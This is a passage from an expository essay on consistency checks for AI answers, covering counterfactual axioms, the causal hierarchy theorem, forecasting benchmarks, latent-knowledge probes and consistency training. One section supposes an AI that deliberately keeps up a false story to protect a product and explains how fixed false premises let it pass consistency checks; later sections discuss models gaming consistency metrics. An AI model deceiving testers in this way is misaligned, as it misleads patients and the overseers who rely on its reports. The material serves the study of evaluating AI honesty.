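A score of 0 on these checks doesn't limit how large the error can be. Suppose every patient in a trial recovers with the drug and none recover without it. An AI says that none recover with the drug, all recover without it, and nobody recovers only if treated. Each answer is wrong by 100 points, the largest error possible, but the answers are consistent with each other. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. No question about those stocks would reveal an inconsistency, as long as all the forecaster's answers fit that prediction.

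Asking more questions doesn't help the checks catch answers that are consistent but wrong, because the score depends only on the answers and the logical links between them. If bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic and the AI keeps giving last year's recovery rates, its answers become wrong but its score stays the same.

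## Models that are consistent and wrong

Consistency checks won't expose an outdated figure, such as last year's recovery rate for an antibiotic. They also won't expose a mistake about how an illness works if all the AI's answers follow from that mistake.

Until the 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren then showed that bacteria cause many of them. Suppose a developer trains an AI only on medical textbooks from 1975, and a tester asks it about a man with an ulcer. He took no antibiotics, his stomach acid stayed high, and a year later he still had the ulcer. He had a bacterial infection, and antibiotics would have cured him whatever his acid level.

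The textbooks amount to a small causal model. Antibiotics don't affect acid, and an ulcer heals if acid falls and not otherwise. The AI answers from that model:

| Had he taken antibiotics... | AI's answer | True answer |
|---|---|---|
| would his acid have fallen? | No | No |
| would the ulcer have healed? | No | Yes |
| and had someone kept his acid high, would the ulcer have healed? | No | Yes |
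| and had another drug lowered his acid, would the ulcer have healed? | Yes | Yes |

Antibiotics would not have lowered the patient's acid, so composition requires the AI to give the same answer about whether they would have cured him, whether someone keeps his acid high or leaves it alone. The AI answers no both times, so it passes the check even though antibiotics would have cured him.

### Why it passes every check

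The AI will also pass any other check of this kind. The axioms are sound, so they hold in every causal model they cover, including false ones. The AI's answers are the solutions to the textbook equations, so they obey the axioms no matter how many questions the tester asks. The axioms are also complete, so there is no other rule of logic that the AI could break.

The same is true of percentages. If the AI also guesses how common each set of background conditions is, its percentages are the exact shares of an imaginary population and are therefore coherent.

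Suppose the tester knows that antibiotics could affect this man's acid and that both could affect his ulcer, but not the reverse. His record doesn't show whether antibiotics would have lowered his acid, or whether the ulcer would have healed with antibiotics alone, with low acid alone, or with both. These four unknowns allow 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 complete accounts of him that fit both the axioms and his record. Only one is true, and the 1975 textbook's account is one of the 15 false ones.

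An AI's choices can also be consistent when its beliefs are wrong. Andrews describes a test in which an AI divides a budget among investments that pay out in different circumstances. If its choices satisfy a certain condition, they fit some set of probabilities and some utility function (a measure of how much the chooser values each payout). But Andrews warns that both could be arbitrary. The textbook AI would keep buying acid-lowering drugs instead of antibiotics, and its choices would look rational.

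### Two worlds that no trial can tell apart

A trial would show that the textbook AI is wrong, because patients on antibiotics would recover far more often than it predicts. But an AI could have every medical record and trial result and still be wrong about individual patients, as an example with two coins shows.

A fair coin decides whether each patient gets a drug (X = 1) or not (X = 0). A second fair coin sets U, a background condition that nobody can measure. Y = 1 means the patient recovers. In one possible world, the inert world, Y = U, so the drug has no effect on anyone. In another, the mixed world, Y = 1 if X differs from U, so the drug cures half the patients and prevents the other half from recovering.

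| Hidden condition | Inert world, with drug | Inert world, without | Mixed world, with drug | Mixed world, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U = 0 | not recovered | not recovered | recovered | not recovered |
| U = 1 | recovered | recovered | not recovered | recovered |

In both worlds, half the patients recover if they take the drug, and half recover if they don't. The records look identical, and so do the results of any trial, however large.

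Bareinboim and colleagues use this example, with the hidden coin labelled the other way round, to ask whether a patient who took a treatment and died would have lived without it. He would certainly have died anyway in the inert world, but he would certainly have lived in the mixed world. A court deciding whether the treatment killed him would need to know which world was the real one, and no clinical trial could show that.

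Suppose the inert world is real but an AI assumes the mixed one. It answers every question about records and trials correctly and never breaks an axiom. But when asked how a patient would have done with the other treatment, it always says the outcome would have been different, which is wrong for every patient.

How much this error matters depends on how the answers are used. It doesn't affect a doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug to a new patient, because the patient's chance of recovery is 50% either way. But someone assigning blame for a death would get the wrong answer every time. The error also matters if researchers might one day measure U. In the mixed world, a test for U would let doctors cure everyone by giving the drug only to patients with U = 0. An AI that wrongly assumed the inert world, where the test would be useless, would advise against developing it.

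An AI that has records but no trials has even more room for error. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a third world with the same records, in which half of all patients recover regardless, a quarter recover only if treated and a quarter never recover. The patients the drug would save never take it, and those who never recover always do. Half of the patients who take the drug recover, and so do half of those who don't take it, so the drug looks useless. In a trial, 75% would recover with it and 50% without.

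### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that these worlds are typical. Their result, the causal hierarchy theorem, concerns three levels of question, about observations, the effects of actions, and counterfactuals.

For some causal models, the answers at one level determine all the answers at the next. For example, trial results determine the counterfactuals if every model that predicts those results also gives the same counterfactual answers. Bareinboim and colleagues call this a collapse and prove that it almost never happens. To make "almost never" exact, they represent each model as a point in a space, using the probabilities it assigns to all counterfactual statements. The points where any collapse happens have a total volume of zero, so a model picked at random from any smooth distribution has zero chance of being one of them.

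The part of the proof about trials and counterfactuals works by swapping outcomes between patients, which we can do in the inert world. There, half the patients recover with or without the drug, and half never recover. If we take one patient from each group and exchange their untreated outcomes, one now recovers only if treated and the other only if untreated. The number who recover with the drug stays the same, as does the number who recover without it, so no trial can detect the swap. Repeating it for all the patients turns the inert world into the mixed one.

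The swap is impossible if no two patients have different outcomes to exchange. If a drug cures everyone and nobody recovers without it, a trial shows what would have happened to every patient. Bareinboim and colleagues give a model like this as an example of the exception.

The theorem guarantees that some other model fits the same data, but not that its answers are very different. In another of their examples, two models agree on every record and every trial about a drug, high blood pressure and survival. Their estimates of the share of patients who would survive both if someone induced high blood pressure and if someone prevented it differ by only half a percentage point. So a tester can't use the theorem to work out how wrong a consistent AI could be in a given case.

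It also does not rule out learning about causes from data. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that researchers can often do this by adding assumptions about how the variables are connected. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) measures how much more is needed in a small version of the problem, where several causal models fit the same individual history but predict different effects of an intervention.

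### Consistent but wrong answers in language models

Testers can directly identify consistent but wrong answers only when they know the truth. *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* (Maasch, Hüyük and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores models in two ways. Answers are externally valid if they match the truth and internally consistent if quantities that should be equal come out equal, both within some tolerance.

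In their simplest example, a model denies that 12 is divisible by both 2 and 3 and also denies that it is divisible by 6, so its answers are consistent but wrong.

Their causal tests use the share of patients who recover only if treated. Suppose a drug works only by lowering fever. For 80% of patients, the fever falls only if they take the drug, and 50% recover only if their fever falls. Then 80% × 50% = 40% recover only if they take the drug. Maasch and colleagues prove that such shares multiply in this way, provided that no hidden factor affects more than one step and that the drug harms nobody. A tester can ask for the three shares separately and compare the overall one with the product of the other two. With a tolerance of 10 points, there are four possible results:

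| Result | Fever falls only with drug | Recovers only if fever falls | Recovers only with drug | Product of the first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 80% | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| Valid and consistent | 80% | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| Wrong but consistent | 40% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Wrong and inconsistent | 80% | 50% | 70% | 40% |
| Valid but inconsistent | 86% | 56% | 33% | 48% |

The last row is possible because of the tolerance. Every figure is within 10 points of the truth, but the overall share and the product err in opposite directions and end up 15 points apart. In the "wrong but consistent" row, the model halves the effect on fever and carries the mistake through correctly, so the consistency check finds a gap of zero.

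Maasch and colleagues tested seven models from the Llama, Phi and GPT families on a maths word problem, with and without prompts to reason step by step. They calculated the shares from the models' replies to a series of questions. The results ranged from wrong and inconsistent to valid and consistent. For every model except OpenAI's o1, errors grew as the causal paths became more complex.

This shows that validity and consistency do not always go together in practice. It is weaker evidence about false beliefs, because the word problem contains all the facts the model needs, so a wrong answer there is a mistake in reasoning. Live forecasts are closer to the case of the ulcer textbooks. In Prophet Arena, the model with the best consistency score for mutually exclusive outcomes was also the least accurate.

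### Looking for the truth inside a model

Researchers have also used consistency to try to find out what a model knows, regardless of what it says. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt examined activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They turned each question into two statements, one answering yes and the other no. Without using the correct answers, they trained a small classifier on the activations to give the two statements probabilities that added up to 100% and were not both near 50%. They hoped that few things in the activations besides truth would fit this pattern. On average, the classifier was slightly more accurate than the model's own replies.

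Farquhar, Varma, Kenton and colleagues (2023) showed in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that a classifier can also get a perfect score by tracking any yes/no property of a question other than the truth of its answer, such as whether it mentions an animal. If the question has the property, the classifier gives the "yes" statement 100% and the "no" statement 0%. Otherwise it does the reverse. Its probabilities always add up to 100% and are always confident, but they don't depend on which answer is correct.

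This also happened in experiments. When the researchers added one of two random words to each prompt, the classifier learned to detect which word had been added. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, it learned what Alice thought. Like the 1975 textbook, Alice's opinions are consistent, so a search for consistency can find them as easily as the truth.

In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), Laurito and colleagues improved the method by grouping similar activations and rescaling each group before training. This made the classifier less likely to pick up distractions like the random words, but they acknowledged that it still does not separate what a model knows from what it simulates someone else knowing.

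### Honest error and a story kept on purpose

The textbook AI has no better answer to give. Another AI might be able to give the correct answer but tell the tester something else, for example because a drug company trained it to protect a product. A consistency check gives both the same score if their answers follow from a single false model.

An AI that deliberately keeps up a false story, unlike one that is simply mistaken, may behave as if it knew the truth in other settings, such as when it chooses a treatment instead of discussing one. So a tester can compare what the AI says with what it does. Andrews cites a 2026 study in which Yamin and colleagues tested whether language models' stated probabilities fully explain their choices, and found that they do not. That weakens the method, because ordinary models already show the mismatch that is supposed to reveal a deliberate falsehood. An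 AI could also keep acting on the false story for as long as the test lasts.

The remedies differ too. Better data should correct the textbook AI, but an AI that withholds correct data needs a change to whatever rewards the withholding.

### Is the truth easier to keep consistent?

The Roman teacher of rhetoric Quintilian wrote that a liar needs a good memory. Liars have to remember their earlier answers and make each new one fit, while people who tell the truth can work out each answer from the facts, which already agree with each other. If this also applies to AI, asking enough questions should expose an AI that lies, and consistency over many questions would be a sign of honesty.

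The argument works well against piecemeal lies. Suppose a man took a drug that damaged his liver, and the damage made him tired. His record shows only that he took the drug and was tired. In separate sessions, a tester asks an AI three questions about him:

- Did the drug damage his liver? No.
- Was he tired? Yes.
- Had he taken the drug and had a second drug kept his liver healthy, would he have been tired? No.

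The AI lied in its first answer and told the truth in the others. These answers violate composition, because if his liver was healthy anyway, keeping it healthy would have changed nothing. Asking the questions in separate sessions helps because the AI can't see its earlier lie and adjust its later answers to match.

But the AI can fix this with one more false statement. Suppose it holds that the drug doesn't damage livers and that a virus made the man tired. Then its third answer becomes yes, and it also answers yes if the tester asks whether he would have been tired without the drug. The AI doesn't have to remember its replies, because they all follow from the two false statements. If those are in its standing instructions, or if training has fixed them in the model, every session starts with them. Reasoning from them takes no more work than reasoning from the truth.

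Unforeseen questions make it a little harder to stay consistent. A tester might ask whether a blood test would have found the virus or whether the man's wife would have caught it, and an AI that improvises might say yes in one session and no in another. But Halpern's results imply that consistent answers about a few variables always fit into some larger model, so the AI can extend the story without contradiction. It only has to extend it the same way each time, and the simplest rule is to assume an ordinary virus and leave the rest of the world as it is.

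Truthful answers can be even harder to keep consistent than false ones. The GPT-5.1 forecaster that Yuan and colleagues tested was not defending a particular account, yet it contradicted itself about events and their opposites. It made a separate estimate each time, as an honest AI has to do with counterfactual questions whose answers nobody knows. An AI that claims no drug ever makes any difference has only one rule to apply and will rarely contradict itself. Consistency is therefore at least as much a sign that an account is simple as that it is true.

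Lying gets harder with each fact that the virus story makes unlikely, such as a normal blood test, a scan that shows liver damage, or other patients who became tired on the same drug. The liar needs an excuse for each one, and each excuse adds claims that someone could check. So a tester learns more from adding checkable facts than from adding questions whose answers nobody can check.

### Tying the answers to facts

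The simplest way to use facts is to put them into the sure-loss program, replacing the AI's answer with the measured value wherever there is one. The AI in the first section that overrated a drug passed its check, although it put recovery without the drug at 20% and the trial had found 50%. It fails when the program uses the trial's figure, because it also said that only 10% of the patients who recovered on the drug would have recovered without it. Nobody can observe that percentage, but 10% is too low to be consistent with the trial's result.

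The trial results still don't determine exactly what share of patients recover only if treated. Tian and Pearl's formulas give a range for that share. The width of the range is the smallest of four percentages from the trial, which are the recovery and non-recovery rates with the drug and without it.

| Recover with drug | Recover without | Share who recover only if treated | Width of range |
|---|---|---|---|
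| 50% | 50% | 0% to 50% | 50 points |
| 70% | 30% | 40% to 70% | 30 points |
| 80% | 50% | 30% to 50% | 20 points |
| 98% | 5% | 93% to 95% | 2 points |

An AI can be wrong by up to the full width of the range without contradicting the trial. The two-coin example is the worst case, because the width equals the smallest of the four percentages, which can never be more than 50. A tester who can choose the cases should prefer treatments with very strong effects, because they make the range narrow, though such cases may also be easier for the AI.

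Breaking the results down by subgroup can narrow the range of answers that fit the data. Suppose a trial finds that 50% of patients recover with the drug and 50% without it, but half the patients have a certain gene. Among patients with the gene, 80% recover with the drug and 20% without it. Among the rest, 20% recover with the drug and 80% without it. The share who recover only if treated must then be between 60% and 80% in the group with the gene and between 0% and 20% in the other group. Over all patients, that is between 30% and 50%, whereas the overall results alone allow anything between 0% and 50%. If an AI claimed that the drug had no effect on anyone, its answer would be consistent with the overall results but not with the subgroup results.

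*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) points out that nobody can re-run a trial on the treated patients without the drug. Researchers can learn more, though, by asking all patients what they would choose and recording the answers before assigning treatment at random. The patients who wanted the drug and didn't get it show how people who choose the drug fare without it, whereas an ordinary trial mixes them with everyone else. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee develop this kind of randomisation for AI systems that take their own first intention into account before acting. This method gives only an average for people who made the same choice, however, and it reveals nothing in the two-coin example because a patient's preference is unrelated to U.

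Assumptions can close any remaining gap. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) notes that each step from observation to intervention to counterfactuals requires either stronger assumptions or more data. One common assumption, that the drug harms nobody, reduces the range to a single figure, the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it. Trial results can refute this assumption if fewer patients recover with the drug than without it, but they can't confirm it. In both two-coin worlds, the difference is zero, so a tester who makes the assumption will conclude that the drug affects nobody. That is correct in the inert world but wrong about every patient in the mixed world, where the tester would mark down an AI that had the right answers.

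## Making a model more consistent, and whether that makes it more accurate

A developer who finds contradictions in a model's answers can correct the answers afterwards or train the model to contradict itself less often. Both easily reduce violations. It is harder to tell whether the answers also become more accurate, and most of the evidence comes from forecasts, which can eventually be checked against what happens.

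### Correcting an answer from its related answers

The trader's best prices under the arbitrage metric are coherent, so they can also serve as corrected answers. Paleka and colleagues built a system called ArbitrageForecaster that uses them in this way. Asked whether a bridge will open by June, it goes through four steps:

1. It writes a related question, such as whether the bridge will fail to open by June.
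2. It puts both questions to an ordinary forecaster, which might answer 50% and 60%.
3. It computes the trader's best prices, here about 45% and 55%.
4. It returns the first price, 45%, as its answer.

This procedure doesn't guarantee consistent answers. Suppose the related question is a rewording, and the ordinary forecaster gives 50% to the first wording, 60% to a rewording of it, and 70% to a rewording of that. ArbitrageForecaster answers the first question by combining 50% and 60%, which gives about 55%. It answers the second by combining 60% and 70%, which gives about 65%. The two answers are still 10 points apart, as they were before the correction.

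Opposites cause less trouble because the opposite of the opposite is the original question, so ArbitrageForecaster works from the same two answers whichever question it gets. A developer can also apply the correction repeatedly, using the corrected forecaster from one round as the starting forecaster for the next, but each round at least doubles the number of questions the underlying model has to answer.

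Paleka and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on the checks for negation, paraphrase and expected evidence. Correcting for a check reduced violations of it, and more rounds reduced them further. The gain was largest for negation and smallest for expected evidence. Correcting for negation and paraphrase together improved consistency on both. But the researchers found no reliable improvement in accuracy or on the checks they had not corrected for.

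This doesn't conflict with the theorem that a coherent set of answers with a better total score always exists. The theorem covers the total for both answers, but ArbitrageForecaster returns only one. If the answer to the related question is worse, mixing it in can cancel the gain.

Yuan and colleagues tested a GPT-5.1 forecaster whose Brier score was 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on their opposites. Replacing each original forecast with the average of that forecast and one minus its forecast for the opposite would remove every contradiction between the two. The new Brier score would be the average of the two old ones, 0.164, minus 0.012, which is a quarter of the average squared violation. That gives 0.152 again, so the original forecasts would be no more accurate.

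### Letting a model decide which answer to trust

Moving to the nearest consistent answers can make a correct forecast worse. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The nearest consistent answers are 45% and 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both answers improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first answer was right and the change makes it wrong.

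The forecaster's reasoning may help decide between the two answers. One forecast might rest on how the party picks its nominee and the other on general-election polls, and someone who read both could combine the evidence. Yuan and colleagues trained a model to do this.

Their system starts from the groups of related questions described earlier (opposites, alternatives and ladders), which average about seven questions each. The GPT-5.1 forecaster answers each question separately and explains its reasoning. A smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then reads the whole group, including the probabilities and the reasoning, and answers yes or no to one question at a time. The new forecast is the probability the smaller model gives to "yes", divided by the total it gives to "yes" and "no".

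During training, the researchers minimised the sum

0.33 × Brier score + 0.34 × distance from the first forecasts + 0.33 × violations.

The middle term is the average squared change to the forecasts, which discourages the model from moving far from GPT-5.1's estimates. The violation term squares the gap for opposites and alternatives. For ladders, it adds up how much more likely each narrower event is rated than the next broader one. Only the original questions count towards the Brier score, because the researchers had no recorded outcomes for the related ones.

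The training questions came from ForecastBench and had all resolved before March 2026. The researchers then tested the model on the later questions that GPT-5.1 had answered, all published after Qwen3.6 was released. Averaged over three training runs, the Brier score fell 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. Squared violations fell by 89% for opposites and 90% for alternatives, and the shortfall on ladders fell by 83%.

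The corrected forecasts still contradict each other. The probabilities of an event and its opposite typically added up to a total about 7 points away from 100%, down from 22. For a set of alternatives, the total was typically off by about 15 points, down from 47.

### Where the accuracy came from

Yuan and colleagues also tested simpler methods and versions of their own method with one part removed. Negative numbers in the table are improvements on the original forecasts.

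| Method | Brier score | Violations, opposites and alternatives | Violations, ladders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest consistent answers | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 revises the group together, told the rules | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Full method without the violation term | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Full method without the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
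| Full method with ten runs of one question in place of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| Untrained GPT-5.1 in place of the trained model | −5.8% | −18% | −2% |

Neither of the two methods that removed every contradiction improved accuracy much. Replacing the answers with the nearest consistent ones improved the Brier score by 2.8%. GPT-5.1 made its forecasts worse when it revised them to fit the rules without seeing the reasoning behind them.

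Removing the violation term from the training did not reduce accuracy, and the difference between −9.3% and −9.7% could easily be due to chance. Replacing the related questions with ten runs of the same question also made no significant difference. But without the reasoning, most of the gain disappeared, and the trained model was about as accurate as the simple projection onto consistent answers.

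So the gain in accuracy seems to have come from reading the evidence behind several forecasts, and the violation term mainly added consistency. Yuan and colleagues conclude that all three parts are needed to improve both accuracy and consistency, which fits the table. These results don't show that greater consistency made the forecasts more accurate.

The full method's advantage in accuracy over plain averaging is also uncertain. A gap as large as the one between −9.3% and −6.6% would arise by chance about one time in five. A developer who cares only about accuracy could therefore average ten runs and skip the training. The full method is clearly better for someone who needs forecasts that are consistent with each other, for example because several decisions depend on them.

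Counterfactual questions have no outcomes to train on, so the accuracy term can't be applied to them. A developer could still group them with questions that a trial has answered, so that the violation term ties the unknown answers to the known ones. Nobody seems to have tried this. One result of Yuan and colleagues is mildly encouraging. The Brier score for opposite events fell by 20%, from 0.176 to 0.141, even though they had no accuracy term in training. However, an event's probability completely determines that of its opposite, whereas a trial usually only narrows the range for a counterfactual answer.

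### Consistency as a by-product of accuracy

Training on outcomes alone can also reduce contradictions. In the table, the version trained without the violation term still cut violations for opposites and alternatives by about half, though its training did present the related questions side by side.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, tested this without showing the model any related questions. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 2,000 yes/no questions from Metaculus and about 52,000 forecasting questions that language models had written from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. The model earned a higher reward for correct answers and for probabilities that matched its chances of being right, but not for consistency.

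The trained model was more accurate on new questions. Chandak and colleagues then ran it on the benchmark of questions about events up to 2028 that Paleka's team had built, with its ten consistency checks. The average arbitrage score fell by 15%, from 0.031 to 0.026, and the average frequentist score by 4%. (The main text of the paper gives improvements of 44% and 19%, which do not match the detailed results in its appendix.)

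The results behind these averages differ widely between checks. The arbitrage score fell by 75% for "and" and by 67% for "consequence". The conditional check improved by 15% and its two-step version by 3%. The negation check got worse, by 46% on the arbitrage score and 37% on the frequentist score.

Chandak and colleagues don't explain the result for negation. One possibility is that the model learned from open-ended questions, where any single guess is usually wrong, to give low probabilities in general. It might then rate both an event and its opposite as unlikely. Whatever the cause, a model can become a better forecaster while contradicting itself more on negation, the simplest check. The comparison covers only one small model before and after training, so it doesn't show how common this is.

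### Rewarding consistency itself

Outcomes are a slow and noisy training signal. A forecaster that gave the winner of an election a 30% chance may have reasoned well, and a careless one gets half of all coin-toss questions right. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore proposes extra rewards alongside the outcome, such as one for consistent reasoning and one for answers to related questions. The paper does not test this proposal.

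Andrews proposes a more exact method, which uses the sure-loss score as a penalty during training. A program generates sets of related events, the model gives a probability for each event, and training reduces the guaranteed loss.

The score suits this purpose because it changes smoothly with the answers and covers every contradiction among them, whereas a penalty based on a few rules could leave some uncorrected. Andrews also suggests describing each problem in several ways and counting contradictions across the descriptions, so that the model learns to ignore wording.

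The earlier answers of 70% (if treated), 30% (if untreated) and 35% (only if treated) have a sure-loss score of (0.70 − 0.30 − 0.35) ÷ 3. Lowering the first answer by one point reduces the score as much as raising either of the others by one point, so the penalty pushes equally hard on all three, whichever of them is wrong. Even if a trial had shown that 70% and 30% were right, the penalty would push both away from the truth.

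Because coherence doesn't restrict which beliefs a model holds, Andrews presents the penalty as a supplement to other training signals, not as an objective by itself. If the penalty were used alone, a model could reduce it to zero by, for example, predicting that every patient recovers with or without any drug.

In a related experiment, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a model on its own later answers. In *From Drift to Coherence*, they had language models answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with each answer visible when the model gave the next. Seeing its own answers gives the model no new information about the question, so its probabilities should not change on average.

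This is a version of the expected-evidence rule. Suppose a model gives option A a 60% chance. The rule allows it to raise this to 70% after writing "A" and lower it to 45% after writing anything else, because the average is still 60% (60% × 70% + 40% × 45%). If it moves to 80% and 50% instead, the average rises to 68%, so its estimate has drifted without new evidence. In the researchers' main example, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

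To remove the drift, Kim and colleagues trained the model to match its early probabilities to its later, more settled ones. This greatly reduced the drift in Llama and in a second model, OLMo-3-7B. Llama's accuracy stayed within about a point of its original level. With five sampled answers added to the prompt, the trained model scored 62.2%, 80.5% and 77.0% on three sets of questions, compared with 61.2%, 80.5% and 78.0% before training, when it was asked each question once. Calibration improved on all three sets with five sampled answers, but got worse on two of them with only one.

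This method trains the model towards whatever it ends up believing, and Kim and colleagues say it stabilises beliefs "regardless of their factual correctness". Their experiment also doesn't cover how a model responds to real new evidence, such as a test result that arrives after its first forecast.

### What training does to the test

A consistency score is useful partly because it correlates with accuracy, at least for some checks. That correlation was found in models that had not been trained to pass the checks, and training can break it. Paleka and colleagues found that ArbitrageForecaster became more consistent without becoming reliably more accurate. They warn that a model trained on consistency could exploit the measure, an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. The small model that learned to copy its first answer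 exploited double counterfactual consistency in this way.

Training forecasters to pass a set of checks can make the checks useless for identifying good forecasters, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose half of all forecasters are good, and that 90% of the good ones and 20% of the poor ones pass the checks. Then 82% of the forecasters that pass are good. If developers train the poor ones until 90% of them pass too, but their forecasts remain poor, only 50% of those that pass are good, the same share as among all forecasters.

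A violation, on the other hand, proves as much as before, whatever the model's training.

Correcting the answers afterwards has the same effect as training. Forecasts moved to the nearest consistent set always pass the checks that define the set, but in Yuan and colleagues' experiment they were only 2.8% more accurate. Anyone testing a finished product should therefore find out whether it adjusts its answers before showing them and, if possible, test the unadjusted answers.

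### Keeping a test useful after training

The simplest precaution is to train on some checks, such as negation and paraphrase, and test on others, such as the conditional check. This would have shown that ArbitrageForecaster's gains did not carry over to other checks. Yuan and colleagues used different questions for training and testing but the same three kinds of relation, so their large drop in violations shows that the training works on new questions, not whether it works for other rules. Chandak and colleagues trained on none of the ten checks, so their smaller improvement is better evidence of a general gain in consistency.

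A held-out check is useful only if it doesn't follow from the ones used in training. The "but" check splits "P or Q" into P and "Q without P". These two can't both happen, so a model that passes the and-or and paraphrase checks, and gives impossible events a probability of 0, will also pass "but". The conditional checks are better candidates, because rules about unconditional answers don't limit the probability a model gives to one event given another. The conditional checks also had the strongest correlation with accuracy overall.

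For counterfactual questions, a developer could train a model on composition and test it on the limits that trial results place on the share of patients who would have recovered anyway. Composition alone doesn't imply those limits.

Paleka and colleagues suggest drawing a few checks at random for each training question. This takes much less computation than applying all of them every time, and it prevents a model from succeeding by satisfying a single rule. The forecaster that always gives 50%, for example, would soon fail a conditional check.

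They also propose an adversary, a second AI that writes checks it expects the model to fail. Andrews similarly suggests having the second model base new problems on the scores from earlier ones. This might work, since a targeted search found contradictions in the chess engine Leela that random sampling had missed. But neither paper tested an adversary, and even a perfect one would find no contradictions in a model whose answers all follow from one consistent but false theory.

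An AI adversary rewarded for finding contradictions also has a reason to write faulty questions. An ambiguous "if", or an "opposite" that isn't quite the opposite, produces contradictions even when every answer is correct. Yuan and colleagues estimated from a random sample how often their question sets were faulty, but that estimate doesn't apply to sets an adversary has selected because the answers clashed. Someone has to check the wording of each set before counting it as a violation or training on it. A model trained on faulty sets would learn to give matching answers to questions whose true answers differ.
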